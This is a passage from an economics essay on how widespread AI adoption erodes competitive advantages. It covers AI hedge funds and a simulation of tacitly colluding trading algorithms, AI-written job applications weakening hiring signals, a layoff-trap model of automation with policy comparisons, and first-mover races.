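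This fits the crowding explanation, but the gap between adopters and non-adopters could also have closed because the non-adopters improved. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* labels a fund as AI-driven if its description mentions AI techniques, so some funds counted as non-adopters may have used AI without saying so.

Generative AI still seems to give hedge funds that use it an edge. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that, after ChatGPT's release, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those that did not. Other kinds of investment company gained nothing. The researchers attribute the hedge funds' advantage to their AI staff and to ChatGPT's ability to analyse information about individual companies.

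Funds rarely disclose which tools they use, so the team inferred adoption from their trades. Goyal (2025), who discussed the paper at a conference, explains that the team measured how much adding ChatGPT's output to ordinary variables helped explain changes in a fund's holdings. A fund whose human analysts reached similar conclusions could be misclassified as a ChatGPT user, though the team also surveyed managers to check the measure.

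The two hedge-fund studies are compatible if they describe different stages of adoption. Machine-learning funds have had years to attract imitators, whereas generative AI was new when Sheng and colleagues studied it. Like the first farmers to plant a better seed, its adopters may have profited because few rivals were using it yet. But the 2-to-4-point gap could include losses adopters inflicted on other funds, so it does not show how much the industry gained.

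### Algorithms that learn to hold back

AI traders might also avoid competing away their profits. In the opening example, two traders each buy 4,000 shares and earn $16,000. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise by $6 instead of $8, and each would earn $18,000. But either could then raise its purchase to 4,500 and earn $20,250, so two traders who met only once would have no reason to limit their purchases to 3,000.

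Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated algorithms that trade repeatedly in the same market. Each algorithm knows what an asset is worth and decides how much to trade, alongside other investors who trade at random or respond only to the price. It learns by trial and error. After each trade, it updates its estimate of the long-run profit from that trade size in that situation. It also tries random trade sizes, but less often over time. The algorithms could not communicate, but they settled on smaller trades and earned more than they would have by competing.

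They did so in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading, the last price showed whether anyone had traded heavily. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after moderate price moves and aggressively after large ones, which punished any trader that had traded too heavily.

When random trading is heavy, the price no longer reveals this, but a flaw in the learning process has a similar effect. If a large trade loses money through bad luck, the algorithm rates it as a poor strategy and rarely tries it again, so the error is not corrected. After a lucky large trade, the algorithm's estimate is too high, but it repeats the trade until the estimate comes down. All the algorithms end up trading too cautiously, and each profits because the others do so.

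In both cases the market becomes less liquid and prices less accurate. Meng and Chen cite this research to support their claim that AI trading squeezes returns, but its main finding is that the traders' profits rise above the competitive level. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the result collusion because the researchers rule out any agreement or intent. The objection matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but it doesn't change the cost to other investors.

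The effect is probably weaker in markets with many funds. Dou and colleagues found more collusion when fewer traders took part, possibly because a trader then gains less by breaking away. In the share example, a trader who stops colluding raises its profit by an eighth when there are two traders, but more than triples it when there are eleven. Each simulation also keeps the number of traders fixed, whereas in a real market high profits would attract new ones.

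### Better prices against their cost

When AI funds compete, other investors and companies get more accurate prices. Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient, although it initially widened the gap between informed and uninformed investors. Accurate prices can help companies decide what to build and help savers avoid overpaying.

The benefit of more accurate prices has to be weighed against the cost of duplicated research. In the opening example, going from one buyer of the forecast to five moves the price $4 closer to the share's value, but the four new buyers spend another $16,000 on information that someone already had. Uninformed sellers lose less, but this comes out of the informed traders' profits, so it is not a gain to society as a whole. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the more accurate price improves decisions by at least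 $16,000. Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether society gains from such spending, and none of the studies of AI funds measures it.

AI forecasting adds more when funds use it to discover different things. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that share prices already adjusted efficiently to earnings reports but were slow to reflect news of company insiders' share dealings. A second fund that uses AI to read earnings reports probably adds little new information to prices, while one that interprets neglected news may add more.

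Similar forecasts can also lead funds to sell together. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that AI funds' returns move together more than those of other hedge funds. This is firmer evidence than Meng and Chen's simulated portfolios, but it does not show that AI funds cause crashes. Funds can also suffer from crowding without modern AI. In August 2007, quantitative funds made extreme losses when they had to cut similar positions at the same time. More uniform forecasts could make such episodes worse. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, much trading depends on differences in belief, and markets become thin when nearly everyone has the same information, so funds in a hurry to sell would find few buyers.

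## AI-written job applications: a signal loses its meaning

Investors who share a forecast compete away its value by trading on it. Job applicants who share a writing tool can similarly reduce the value of a good application letter, because employers learn little from it once anyone can produce one.

Employers need such clues because they choose among many candidates, sometimes 250 or more, whose ability they can't see. Wages alone don't tell them whom to hire because, as Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out, firms don't keep lowering the salary until only one person applies. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an action signals ability if it is easier for able people than for others, so that only able people find it worthwhile. Spence had education in mind, but a letter tailored to one job can work the same way. A programmer who understands the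 task can sketch a solution in a couple of minutes, while a weaker one has to puzzle over it first.

### One job and ten applicants

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five strong and five weak candidates apply for one job. The job is worth $200 to whoever gets it, and a strong worker is worth $300 more to the employer than a weak one. Writing a tailored letter takes $10 worth of effort for a strong candidate and $80 worth for a weak one. A generic letter takes no effort.

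Before AI, the five strong candidates send tailored letters and the employer picks one of them at random. Each has a 20 per cent chance of getting the job. That chance is worth $40, or $30 after subtracting the $10 of effort it takes to write the letter. A weak candidate who also wrote a tailored letter would have a one-in-six chance, worth about $33, but writing it would take $80 of effort. The weak candidates therefore send generic letters, and the employer always hires someone strong.

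AI then makes tailored letters free for everyone. Weak candidates start sending them because they no longer take $80 of effort, and strong candidates use AI because it saves them $10. The employer now receives ten good letters for the same one job.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters | 5 | 10 |
| Each strong candidate's chance of the job | 20% | 10% |
| Each weak candidate's chance of the job | 0 | 10% |
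| Each strong candidate's average gain | $30 | $20 |
| Each weak candidate's average gain | 0 | $20 |
| Chance that the employer hires a strong candidate | 100% | 50% |

A strong candidate can't solve this problem by refusing to use AI. A tailored letter written by hand looks like the other nine, so its author still has a 10 per cent chance but gains only $10 once the effort of writing is subtracted. A generic letter takes no effort, but the employer will set it aside and its author will gain nothing, unless the employer has stopped paying attention to letters.

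Strong candidates are therefore in a Red Queen race, but weak candidates are better off. Applicants as a group gain $50, the cost of the writing they no longer do. The employer loses $150 on average, so society loses $100. If a strong worker were worth less than $100 more than a weak one, society would gain, because writing the letters would have cost more than the better hire was worth.

### What changed on Freelancer.com

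In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this kind of signalling on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs by sending a brief letter and a price. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the website added its own letter-writing tool in April 2023.

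To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model mark letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job and understood its goal. Letters that a freelancer had copied almost word for word from another application got no marks for tailoring. The researchers also measured how long freelancers took to apply after opening a job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

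In that earlier period, a letter one standard deviation better on this scale helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was about $149. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This fits Spence's theory, in which employers value a signal because it helps them predict something they can't see.

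From late March 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only $15. Letters written with the website's tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, against 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written letters, those that took longer scored lower. Scores no longer predicted five-star ratings, although the time a freelancer had spent still did. Employers could not see that time and could no longer judge it well from the letter.

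Applications per job rose from 29 to 63 while the share of jobs filled fell by about 3 per cent, so each application's chance of success fell by more than half. AI may not be the main reason for the increase. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports no large jump in applications in the months around the launch of the website's tool. The website limits how many applications each freelancer can send.

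### Simulating a market without letters

AI may also have changed how freelancers do the work, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of losing the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred each freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job from their price and time spent applying. They then simulated the same market without letters, where employers could judge freelancers only by price and visible facts such as reputation and country.

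| Outcome | Simulated change without letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Freelancers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain from the market | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Able freelancers lose partly because employers can't recognise them. They also tend to have higher costs, which hurts them when employers choose more by price. Employers hire less able people but pay them less, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The employer bore the loss in the ten-applicant example because the wage was fixed. In the simulation, freelancers compete on price and bear most of the loss, even though they no longer spend time writing.

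The researchers did not test anyone's coding. They inferred ability partly from the effort put into applying, so a good programmer who rushed their letters would count as less able. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still placed some value on tailored letters.

Actual outcomes have changed less than the simulation might suggest. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs completed during the five months after the tool's launch. They think employers made up for the less informative letters by looking more closely at work histories. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible facts about freelancers, including reputation, explain only about 3 per cent of differences in ability, so work histories may be a poor substitute. AI may also have helped weaker programmers finish jobs, which would hide a decline in the quality of hiring.

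### Whether applicants can refuse to use AI

Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how closely a letter's keywords matched the job post. They counted a callback when an employer contacted an applicant privately. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened by 36 per cent even for letters written without the tool, though some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT. Strong candidates who wrote their own letters therefore probably lost some of the benefit of tailoring too. Employers still favoured tailored letters over generic ones to some extent.

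The evidence that applicants gain from using AI is weaker. Access to the tool seemed to raise a freelancer's chance of a callback by about 5 per cent, but Cui and colleagues regard this estimate as only suggestive.

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote an application letter to one of four large companies. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters who didn't know this gave higher marks to letters from the ChatGPT group, and the weakest candidates' letters improved most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview these students. ChatGPT had improved the standard passages, while recruiters cared more about clarity and why the student wanted the job. An experiment this small could miss a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to think that a candidate for this kind of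 job must use AI.

In a second experiment with 401 recruiters, those who knew which letters involved AI were more likely to invite applicants who wrote the best letters without it. A strong writer could therefore gain by proving they hadn't used AI, but this would be hard to prove, since recruiters who had to guess did no better than chance.

### Research assistants and their supervisors

Sometimes an applicant's employer adopts AI, rather than the applicant. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* models pre-doctoral research assistants, who work for professors at low pay in the hope of a recommendation to a leading PhD programme. If 200 assistants with strong recommendations compete for 100 places, each has a 50 per cent chance. If professors then use AI to raise their assistants' output, and 400 assistants earn strong recommendations as a result, the chance falls to 25 per cent. A professor who did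 not use AI would hurt their own assistant's chances and barely improve those of the others.

The paper concludes that everyone involved would be better off if professors could agree not to escalate. This is not a full Red Queen equilibrium, because professors could still use AI for research under that agreement, and in the model they value the extra papers it helps them produce.

AI also makes routine work a weaker sign of an assistant's ability. Suppose that half of assistants are strong and that, before AI, 80 per cent of strong assistants and 20 per cent of weak ones produced polished code. An assistant with polished code then had an 80 per cent chance of being strong. If AI raises the two shares to 95 and 90 per cent, that chance falls to 51 per cent. Professors who want admissions committees to trust their recommendations would have to base them on assistants' original ideas instead.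 The paper warns that this may favour students from elite universities, who often get more training in developing such ideas.

The argument is purely theoretical, but there is a precedent in academic publishing, where researchers were increasing their efforts well before generative AI made it easier to do so. The paper cites research finding that submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while acceptance rates fell from about 15 to 6 per cent. The average published paper became almost three times as long.

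### How employers respond

Employers can look for signals that are harder to fake. After the tool's launch on Freelancer.com, the link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks became 22 per cent stronger. This helps employers distinguish between established freelancers but makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Other checks cost employers money. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had people write job applications or business pitches in a field they knew and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators guessed which writers were experts. Their errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent when writers could use ChatGPT, although the increase on one measure was too small to distinguish from chance. They were also willing to pay 6 to 9 per cent more for a background check or market research. In a follow-up survey about hiring,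 interviews were the most popular alternative to written applications.

In the ten-applicant example, suppose an interview costs the employer $30 and reveals whether a candidate is strong. The employer needs about 1.8 interviews on average to find a strong candidate, which cost $55. This is worth paying to avoid an average loss of $150, and it is close to the $50 of effort that candidates once put into letters. But if free letters also attract ten more weak applicants, the average rises to 3.5 interviews, which cost $105.

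AI screening could reduce the work of sorting so many applications, and Cowgill and colleagues cite research in which machine learning made screening more accurate. But if everyone's letter is equally good, software that reads only letters can't tell the candidates apart. If it rewards particular phrases, applicants can have their own software add them, which would start a second race. Screening software is more likely to help if it also uses work histories or supervised tests.

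*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* recommends live coding, spoken explanations and records of how a piece of work developed. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs. These methods help employers tell candidates apart only if weak candidates find them harder than strong ones do, so a test that candidates take at home with AI may be no better than a cover letter.

Extra effort may also become a signal again. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the tool's button. Cui and colleagues found that the same freelancer was more likely to win a job after editing for longer. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of winning, compared with an average chance of 0.44 per cent. This may be because freelancers edit more when a job suits them. But if the editing itself impresses employers, applicants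 have a reason to compete on effort again, starting from an AI draft.

### Good workers who write badly

The ten-applicant example assumed that strong candidates find it easier to write good letters, but some capable people write poorly. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. Software suggested corrections to some of them but did not write for them. Employers hired this group 8 per cent more often, at 10 per cent higher wages, and there was no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the work. Clearer writing seems to have helped employers recognise ability that errors had hidden. Some of the extra jobs may have come at the expense of applicants without the software, so the result does not show that total hiring rose.

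Generative AI can have the same benefit if it helps strong candidates more than weak ones. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts overall. But among people from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and there was some evidence that evaluators judged this group more accurately as a result. These experts may have known enough of their field's English vocabulary to guide ChatGPT well.

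Such candidates can gain even when AI makes letters less informative overall. If one of the five strong candidates in the example had been unable to write a tailored letter before AI, that person's chance of getting the job would rise from zero to 10 per cent, while the chance for each of the other four would fall from 25 to 10 per cent.

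## Automation and the demand that firms share

Firms that replace workers with AI may weaken the consumer spending that every firm relies on, much as applicants who use AI weaken a signal that every applicant relies on. People who lose their jobs buy less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to firms other than the one that dismissed them. Economists call this loss to other firms a demand externality. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model its effects in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

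### Seven firms that share their customers

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven identical firms. To put their case in dollars, suppose each firm has 1,000 workers, each paid $100,000 a year to do one task, and AI can do a task for $30,000 a year. Automating a task saves the firm $70,000 a year (s in the model) and eliminates one worker's job. Displaced workers replace 30 per cent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so each is $70,000 a year poorer. Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products, so each automated task reduces the firms' combined sales by $35,000 a year (ℓ).

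Firms also have to pay to fit AI into their operations, and they start with the easiest tasks. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα. If k is $100,000, the first task costs almost nothing to integrate and the last costs $100,000.

All seven firms sell the same product at the same price, so they split customers' spending equally. When one of N firms automates another task, its own sales fall by only ℓ/N. It therefore keeps automating until s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, which gives

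α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Here ℓ/N is $5,000, so each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks. If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the full $35,000 of lost sales and choose

α = (s − ℓ)/k

or 35 per cent, which is the cooperative benchmark. The gap between the two rates is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

or 30 percentage points.

To compare profits, suppose that other customers spend $1 billion a year on the firms' products, no matter how much the firms automate. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year for each firm.

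| | No automation | 35% of tasks | 65% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 192.9 | 180.6 | 170.1 |
| Costs | 100.0 | 81.6 | 75.6 |
| Profit | 92.9 | 99.0 | 94.5 |
| Income of current and displaced workers | 100.0 | 75.5 | 54.5 |

When the firms automate 65 per cent of tasks instead of 35 per cent, each earns $4.5 million less and its workers lose $21 million. That $4.5 million is nearly three-quarters of the profit that automation could have added. But each firm still earns $1.6 million more than if none had automated, so this is not a Red Queen equilibrium.

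A firm that refused to automate while the other six went ahead would earn only $73.4 million. Its rivals' layoffs would reduce its sales by $19.5 million whether or not it automated, so by refusing it would only give up the savings. Automating 65 per cent of tasks is therefore a dominant strategy, even for a firm that can foresee the damage.

### When firms end up worse off than before

In this example the firms come close to losing their entire gain. Setting the profit at the equilibrium rate equal to the profit with no automation shows that, as long as firms automate only some of their tasks, they end up worse off if

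s < ℓ(2 − 1/N)

With seven firms, the right side is $65,000, just below the $70,000 saving. If AI cost $40,000 a task instead of $30,000, the result would be a Red Queen equilibrium in which each firm automated 55 per cent of its tasks and earned $1.4 million less than if none had automated.

More competition has a similar effect, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. In the next table, AI again costs $30,000 a task, and only the number of firms changes.

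| Number of firms | Tasks each automates | Change in each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.1 million |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.6 million |
| 7 | 65% | +$1.6 million |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it chooses the cooperative rate. When there are very many firms, each automates twice as much and earns what it did at the start.

Falk and Tsoukalas give a stricter condition for the case in which integration costs nothing. Each firm then automates everything if s is above ℓ/N and nothing otherwise. If s is also below ℓ, all the firms end up worse off. Suppose AI costs $80,000 a task, so s is $20,000. Each of the seven firms replaces all its workers and saves $20 million, but its sales fall by $35 million. The game is a prisoner's dilemma that leaves each firm $15 million worse off.

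Firms are most likely to lose when AI is only a little cheaper than the workers it replaces. If integration were free and AI cost $30,000 a task, the firms would still replace everyone, but each would earn $35 million more than before. Workers would lose the same income in both cases.

Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, calls this result Marx's concept of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. Competition forces each firm to adopt labour-saving machines to survive, and together the firms undermine the conditions they all need. The comparison fits the case where AI is barely cheaper than labour, but the model does not imply that competition always has this effect, since the firms in the main example gained from automation, though less than they could have.

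The threat of automation can also keep competitors out of a market. Suppose AI costs $80,000 a task, integration is free, and workers spend all their income on the firms' products, so that ℓ is $70,000. With three firms, each would lose $23,333 in sales for every task it automated, more than the $20,000 it would save, so none automates. With four, each would lose only $17,500 per task, and all would automate everything. If other customers spend $600 million a year, three firms earn $200 million each, while four would earn $100 million each instead of the $150 million they would earn without AI. A fourth firm that would have to spend $125 million a year to enter therefore stays out, and the three existing firms keep their profits without automating.

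### Better AI and the Red Queen effect

So far AI has produced the same amount per task as a worker. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of customers' spending. If each AI task produces φ times as much as a worker, and customers spend D in total, automating one more task brings a firm extra sales worth

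D(φ − 1)(N − 1) / (N²[1 + (φ − 1)α]L)

where L is the number of tasks in each firm. Suppose AI produces 10 per cent more than a worker in the seven-firm example. The extra sales are then worth about $13,000 a task, and each firm automates 78 per cent of its tasks instead of 65 per cent.

All seven firms expand equally, so none takes business from the others and none gets these sales. Total spending depends on people's incomes, so the price falls until the extra output is sold. The cooperative rate is still 35 per cent, and the gap widens from 30 to 43 percentage points. Each firm now earns about $3.2 million less than if none had automated. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, and with these numbers it turns a modest gain into a Red Queen equilibrium.

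Cheaper AI does not widen the gap between the share of tasks that firms automate and the cooperative rate. If the cost per task fell from $30,000 to $15,000 and AI produced no more than a worker, firms would automate 80 per cent of tasks and the cooperative rate would rise to 50 per cent. The gap would remain 30 points because a cost saving is worth the same to a firm whatever its rivals do, whereas a firm can gain market share only by taking it from rivals.

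The calculation leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods. When AI produces 10 per cent more per task, the firms' output rises by about 8 per cent and the price falls by about a fifth. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, the sum of profits and wages in dollars, understates what people gain from this, and they do not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall.

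The same omission matters in the basic model. When firms automate 65 per cent of tasks, they sell the same quantity as before at a price about 12 per cent lower. The goods that displaced workers can no longer afford go to the other customers, whose share of the output rises from 74 to 84 per cent. Workers and owners both lose compared with the cooperative rate, but whether society as a whole loses depends on how much the other customers gain.

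### Where the lost spending goes

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much workers spend on the products of the firms that employ them. Half of their income is a lot to spend on one industry's products. If they spent 2 per cent of it there, each automated task would reduce the industry's sales by $1,400, and the seven firms would automate 69.8 per cent of tasks, although 68.6 per cent would maximise their combined profit.

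Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry. This is a good reply, but it changes who would have to cooperate. An agreement among software companies would do little to protect their profits if most of the lost sales were at supermarkets and car makers. The firms that share the demand would then make up most of the consumer economy, far too many firms to reach an agreement.

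The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, firms in the main example would automate 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65 per cent, while the cooperative rate would stay at 35 per cent. With these numbers, automation moves income from workers to owners dollar for dollar, so the remaining gap comes entirely from integration costs. The model treats that money as lost, although it must be income for the engineers and suppliers who do the work, and they might spend some of it on the firms' products.

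Falling wages would discourage automation but not bring it down to the cooperative rate. If pay for workers who kept their jobs fell 35 per cent, from $100,000 to $65,000, firms would still automate about 32 per cent of tasks, 20 percentage points more than the cooperative rate.

Spending may also return through the rest of the economy. Owners save more of their income than workers do, and extra saving normally lowers interest rates, which leads other people and firms to borrow and spend more. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that if this worked smoothly, demand would move elsewhere instead of disappearing, and there would be no case for a corrective tax. They argue that it fails when interest rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. They add that makers of everyday goods can't quickly switch to selling what wealthy owners buy. These points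 are plausible, but they can't be tested in the model because it has no interest rate. Sales could also shift from supermarkets to yacht builders without any fall in total spending.

Workers can have as much to spend even if their share of national income falls. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which AI makes GDP 32.4 per cent higher by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, while labour's share falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. Total labour income hardly changes, because workers get a smaller share of a larger economy, though the workers who gain need not be the ones who lost their jobs. Much depends on whether total spending can grow, and in the layoff model it cannot, even when AI raises output.

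### What happens to displaced workers

Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan as evidence that workers do not fully recover. It found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the 1980s had long-term losses of about 25 per cent of their annual earnings. That is much less than the 70 per cent loss in the seven-firm example. With a 25 per cent loss, ℓ falls to $12,500, firms automate 68 per cent of tasks and the cooperative rate is 57.5 per cent. Each firm gains about $16 million from automation, about $0.6 million less than the most it could have gained.

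AI could cause larger losses than those closures did, especially if many people with similar skills had to look for work at the same time. The losses could also be smaller. In the model, each automated task eliminates a job, but Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks but perhaps not whole jobs. Workers who keep their jobs and move to other tasks do not have to cut their spending.

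If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too little. If those workers earn 20 per cent more than before, for example, each automated task adds $10,000 to the firms' combined sales, but the firm that automates receives only a seventh of that. Firms then automate about 71 per cent of tasks, when 80 per cent would maximise their combined profit, and a subsidy for automation would raise both profits and wages. Falk and Tsoukalas think displaced workers are unlikely to find better-paid jobs in the near term, because such workers have suffered losses in the past, though they note that new technology has often led to better-paid work eventually.

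Firms may also automate too little. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, model workers who have to train the AI system that will take their jobs. These workers can hold back what they know, for example by dealing with customers through channels the system does not record, so the firm has to pay them more to cooperate. If it can pay only wages, it may train AI more slowly and adopt it less often than would be efficient. Both models are theoretical and do not show which effect is larger.

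There is little sign yet of the full trap. *The AI Layoff Trap* opens with the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The paper also cites early evidence that AI has affected entry-level workers most. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, is more cautious about that evidence, noting that AI models could do very little in 2022, when the period its brief examines begins, and that rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may also have contributed.

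Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs had not reached the scale at which the trap would be visible, and propose looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs. That test would be hard to interpret because profits can also fall when a cost-saving technology leads firms to cut prices, as happened to both firms in the earlier example of two firms that choose how much to produce. Better evidence would show that firms lost sales because laid-off workers were spending less.

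### Six policies compared

Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by asking whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. The table applies their formulas to the seven-firm example, in which AI and workers produce equal amounts.

| Policy | Firms automate | Cooperative rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Retraining that raises replaced income from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
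| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Half of profits paid to workers | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% for members, 65% for others | 35% | 15 points for members |
| Tax of $30,000 per automated task | 35% | 35% | None |

Retraining narrows the gap by making layoffs less damaging, even though firms automate slightly more. It closes the gap only if displaced workers recover all their lost income. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job, works the same way in the model. Both help workers even if the demand externality turns out to be small. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying such help.

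A basic income adds the same amount to customers' spending however many tasks a firm automates, so it does not affect how many the firm chooses to automate. It can even widen the gap, because higher sales attract new firms and each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage. A profits tax fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 20 per cent of profits, a firm keeps 80 per cent at every rate of automation, so the rate that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it.

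Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the firms' customers, but too little. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave its workers would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

Firms could in principle agree to limit automation. If all seven held it to 35 per cent, each would earn $99 million, but one that secretly went back to 65 per cent would earn another $4.5 million. Its rivals would struggle to detect this, because they can't see how it organises its work. If only some firms agreed, the others would benefit from their restraint without sharing the cost. Workers can't solve the problem by bargaining with their own employer, because most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

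The remaining policy is the automation tax, which economists call Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, because it charges people for the harm they do to others. A firm already bears $5,000 of the $35,000 in lost sales from each automated task, so the tax is the other $30,000, or ℓ(1 − 1/N). The firm then counts the full loss and stops automating at 35 per cent. A subsidy of $30,000 for each task that a person still does would have the same effect on a firm's decision, but it is not among the six policies and the government would have to pay for it.

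Owners benefit from the tax only if they get the money back. Each firm would pay $10.5 million a year and keep $88.5 million. That is less than it earns with no tax and less than it earned before anyone automated. An equal refund to every firm, regardless of how much it automates, would bring each firm's profit to $99 million. But the refund would go to the firms that laid people off, and the displaced workers would get none of it. If the government spent the money on retraining instead, the tax could fall over time. If 60 per cent of lost income were replaced, the right rate would be about $17,000.

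Santens accepts the case for the tax but disputes how the paper treats basic income. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) proposes exempting firms that share AI's gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. In the model, shorter hours at full pay and direct payments would keep up workers' spending. Lower prices would not, because firms' total sales depend on how much money customers have. Customers would still benefit from lower prices, but the model leaves that benefit out.

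Setting the right tax would be difficult. The government would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, though it might get a rough estimate from payroll records and purchases of AI services. Firms might also move the automated work abroad. And if AI produced 10 per cent more per task than workers, the tax would have to rise from $30,000 to about $45,000 to cancel the incentive to take market share.

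American taxes currently encourage automation. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax at 25.5 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on software and equipment. It cites research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that this difference has led firms to automate work even when machines have little or no advantage over people. In the layoff model, this kind of automation is the most likely to leave firms worse off too. Taxing labour and machines more equally would therefore reduce some of the excess automation without a new tax on each automated task.

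If AI becomes cheap enough, there is no excess automation for the automation tax to correct. For example, if k falls to $50,000 and AI costs $15,000 a task or less, firms that cooperated to maximise their profits would automate everything, just as competing firms would. Workers would still lose their jobs, and Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. The profits tax would not discourage useful automation, and some of the money would return to the firms when people spent it.

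## Which adopters keep an advantage

Most of the examples so far use identical firms that can all buy the same technology, so none is ahead once everyone has adopted it. But a real firm may have a head start, data or skills that rivals can't copy, or enough sales to spread a fixed cost over many units. Barriers to entry may also keep new competitors out. Any of these can leave one adopter better off while the same technology makes the others worse off.

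Private data can help an adopter keep an advantage. In the earlier example of two firms that choose how much to produce, the technology cut both firms' unit costs from $40 to $34. Suppose instead that one firm has better records to feed into it, so its unit cost falls to $31 while its rival's falls only to $37, and that each firm pays a $60 fee.

| | Neither adopts | Both adopt, equal savings | Both adopt, unequal savings |
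|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $56 | $56 |
| Profit of the firm with better data | $400 | $424 | $565 |
| Profit of the other firm | $400 | $424 | $301 |

Customers pay $56 either way. The firm with better data gains $165. The other firm loses $99 but still adopts, because it would earn only $289 without the technology.

Size has a similar effect when the technology has a fixed cost. Software that costs $1 million a year and cuts expenses by 1 per cent saves $5 million for a company that spends $500 million, but only $500,000 for one that spends $50 million. Such an advantage lasts only while rivals struggle to reach the same size or collect similar data, because the leader's profits will attract any who can do so cheaply.

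### The race to be first

Any firm can try to gain a head start by adopting before its rivals, but Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that two firms racing to be first can use up everything the winner stood to gain. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, sets out the argument in terms of four profit levels, which the earlier two-firm example supplies. With equal savings and before any fee, each firm earns $400 a year if neither has adopted and $484 if both have. If only one has adopted, it earns $576 and its rival earns $324.

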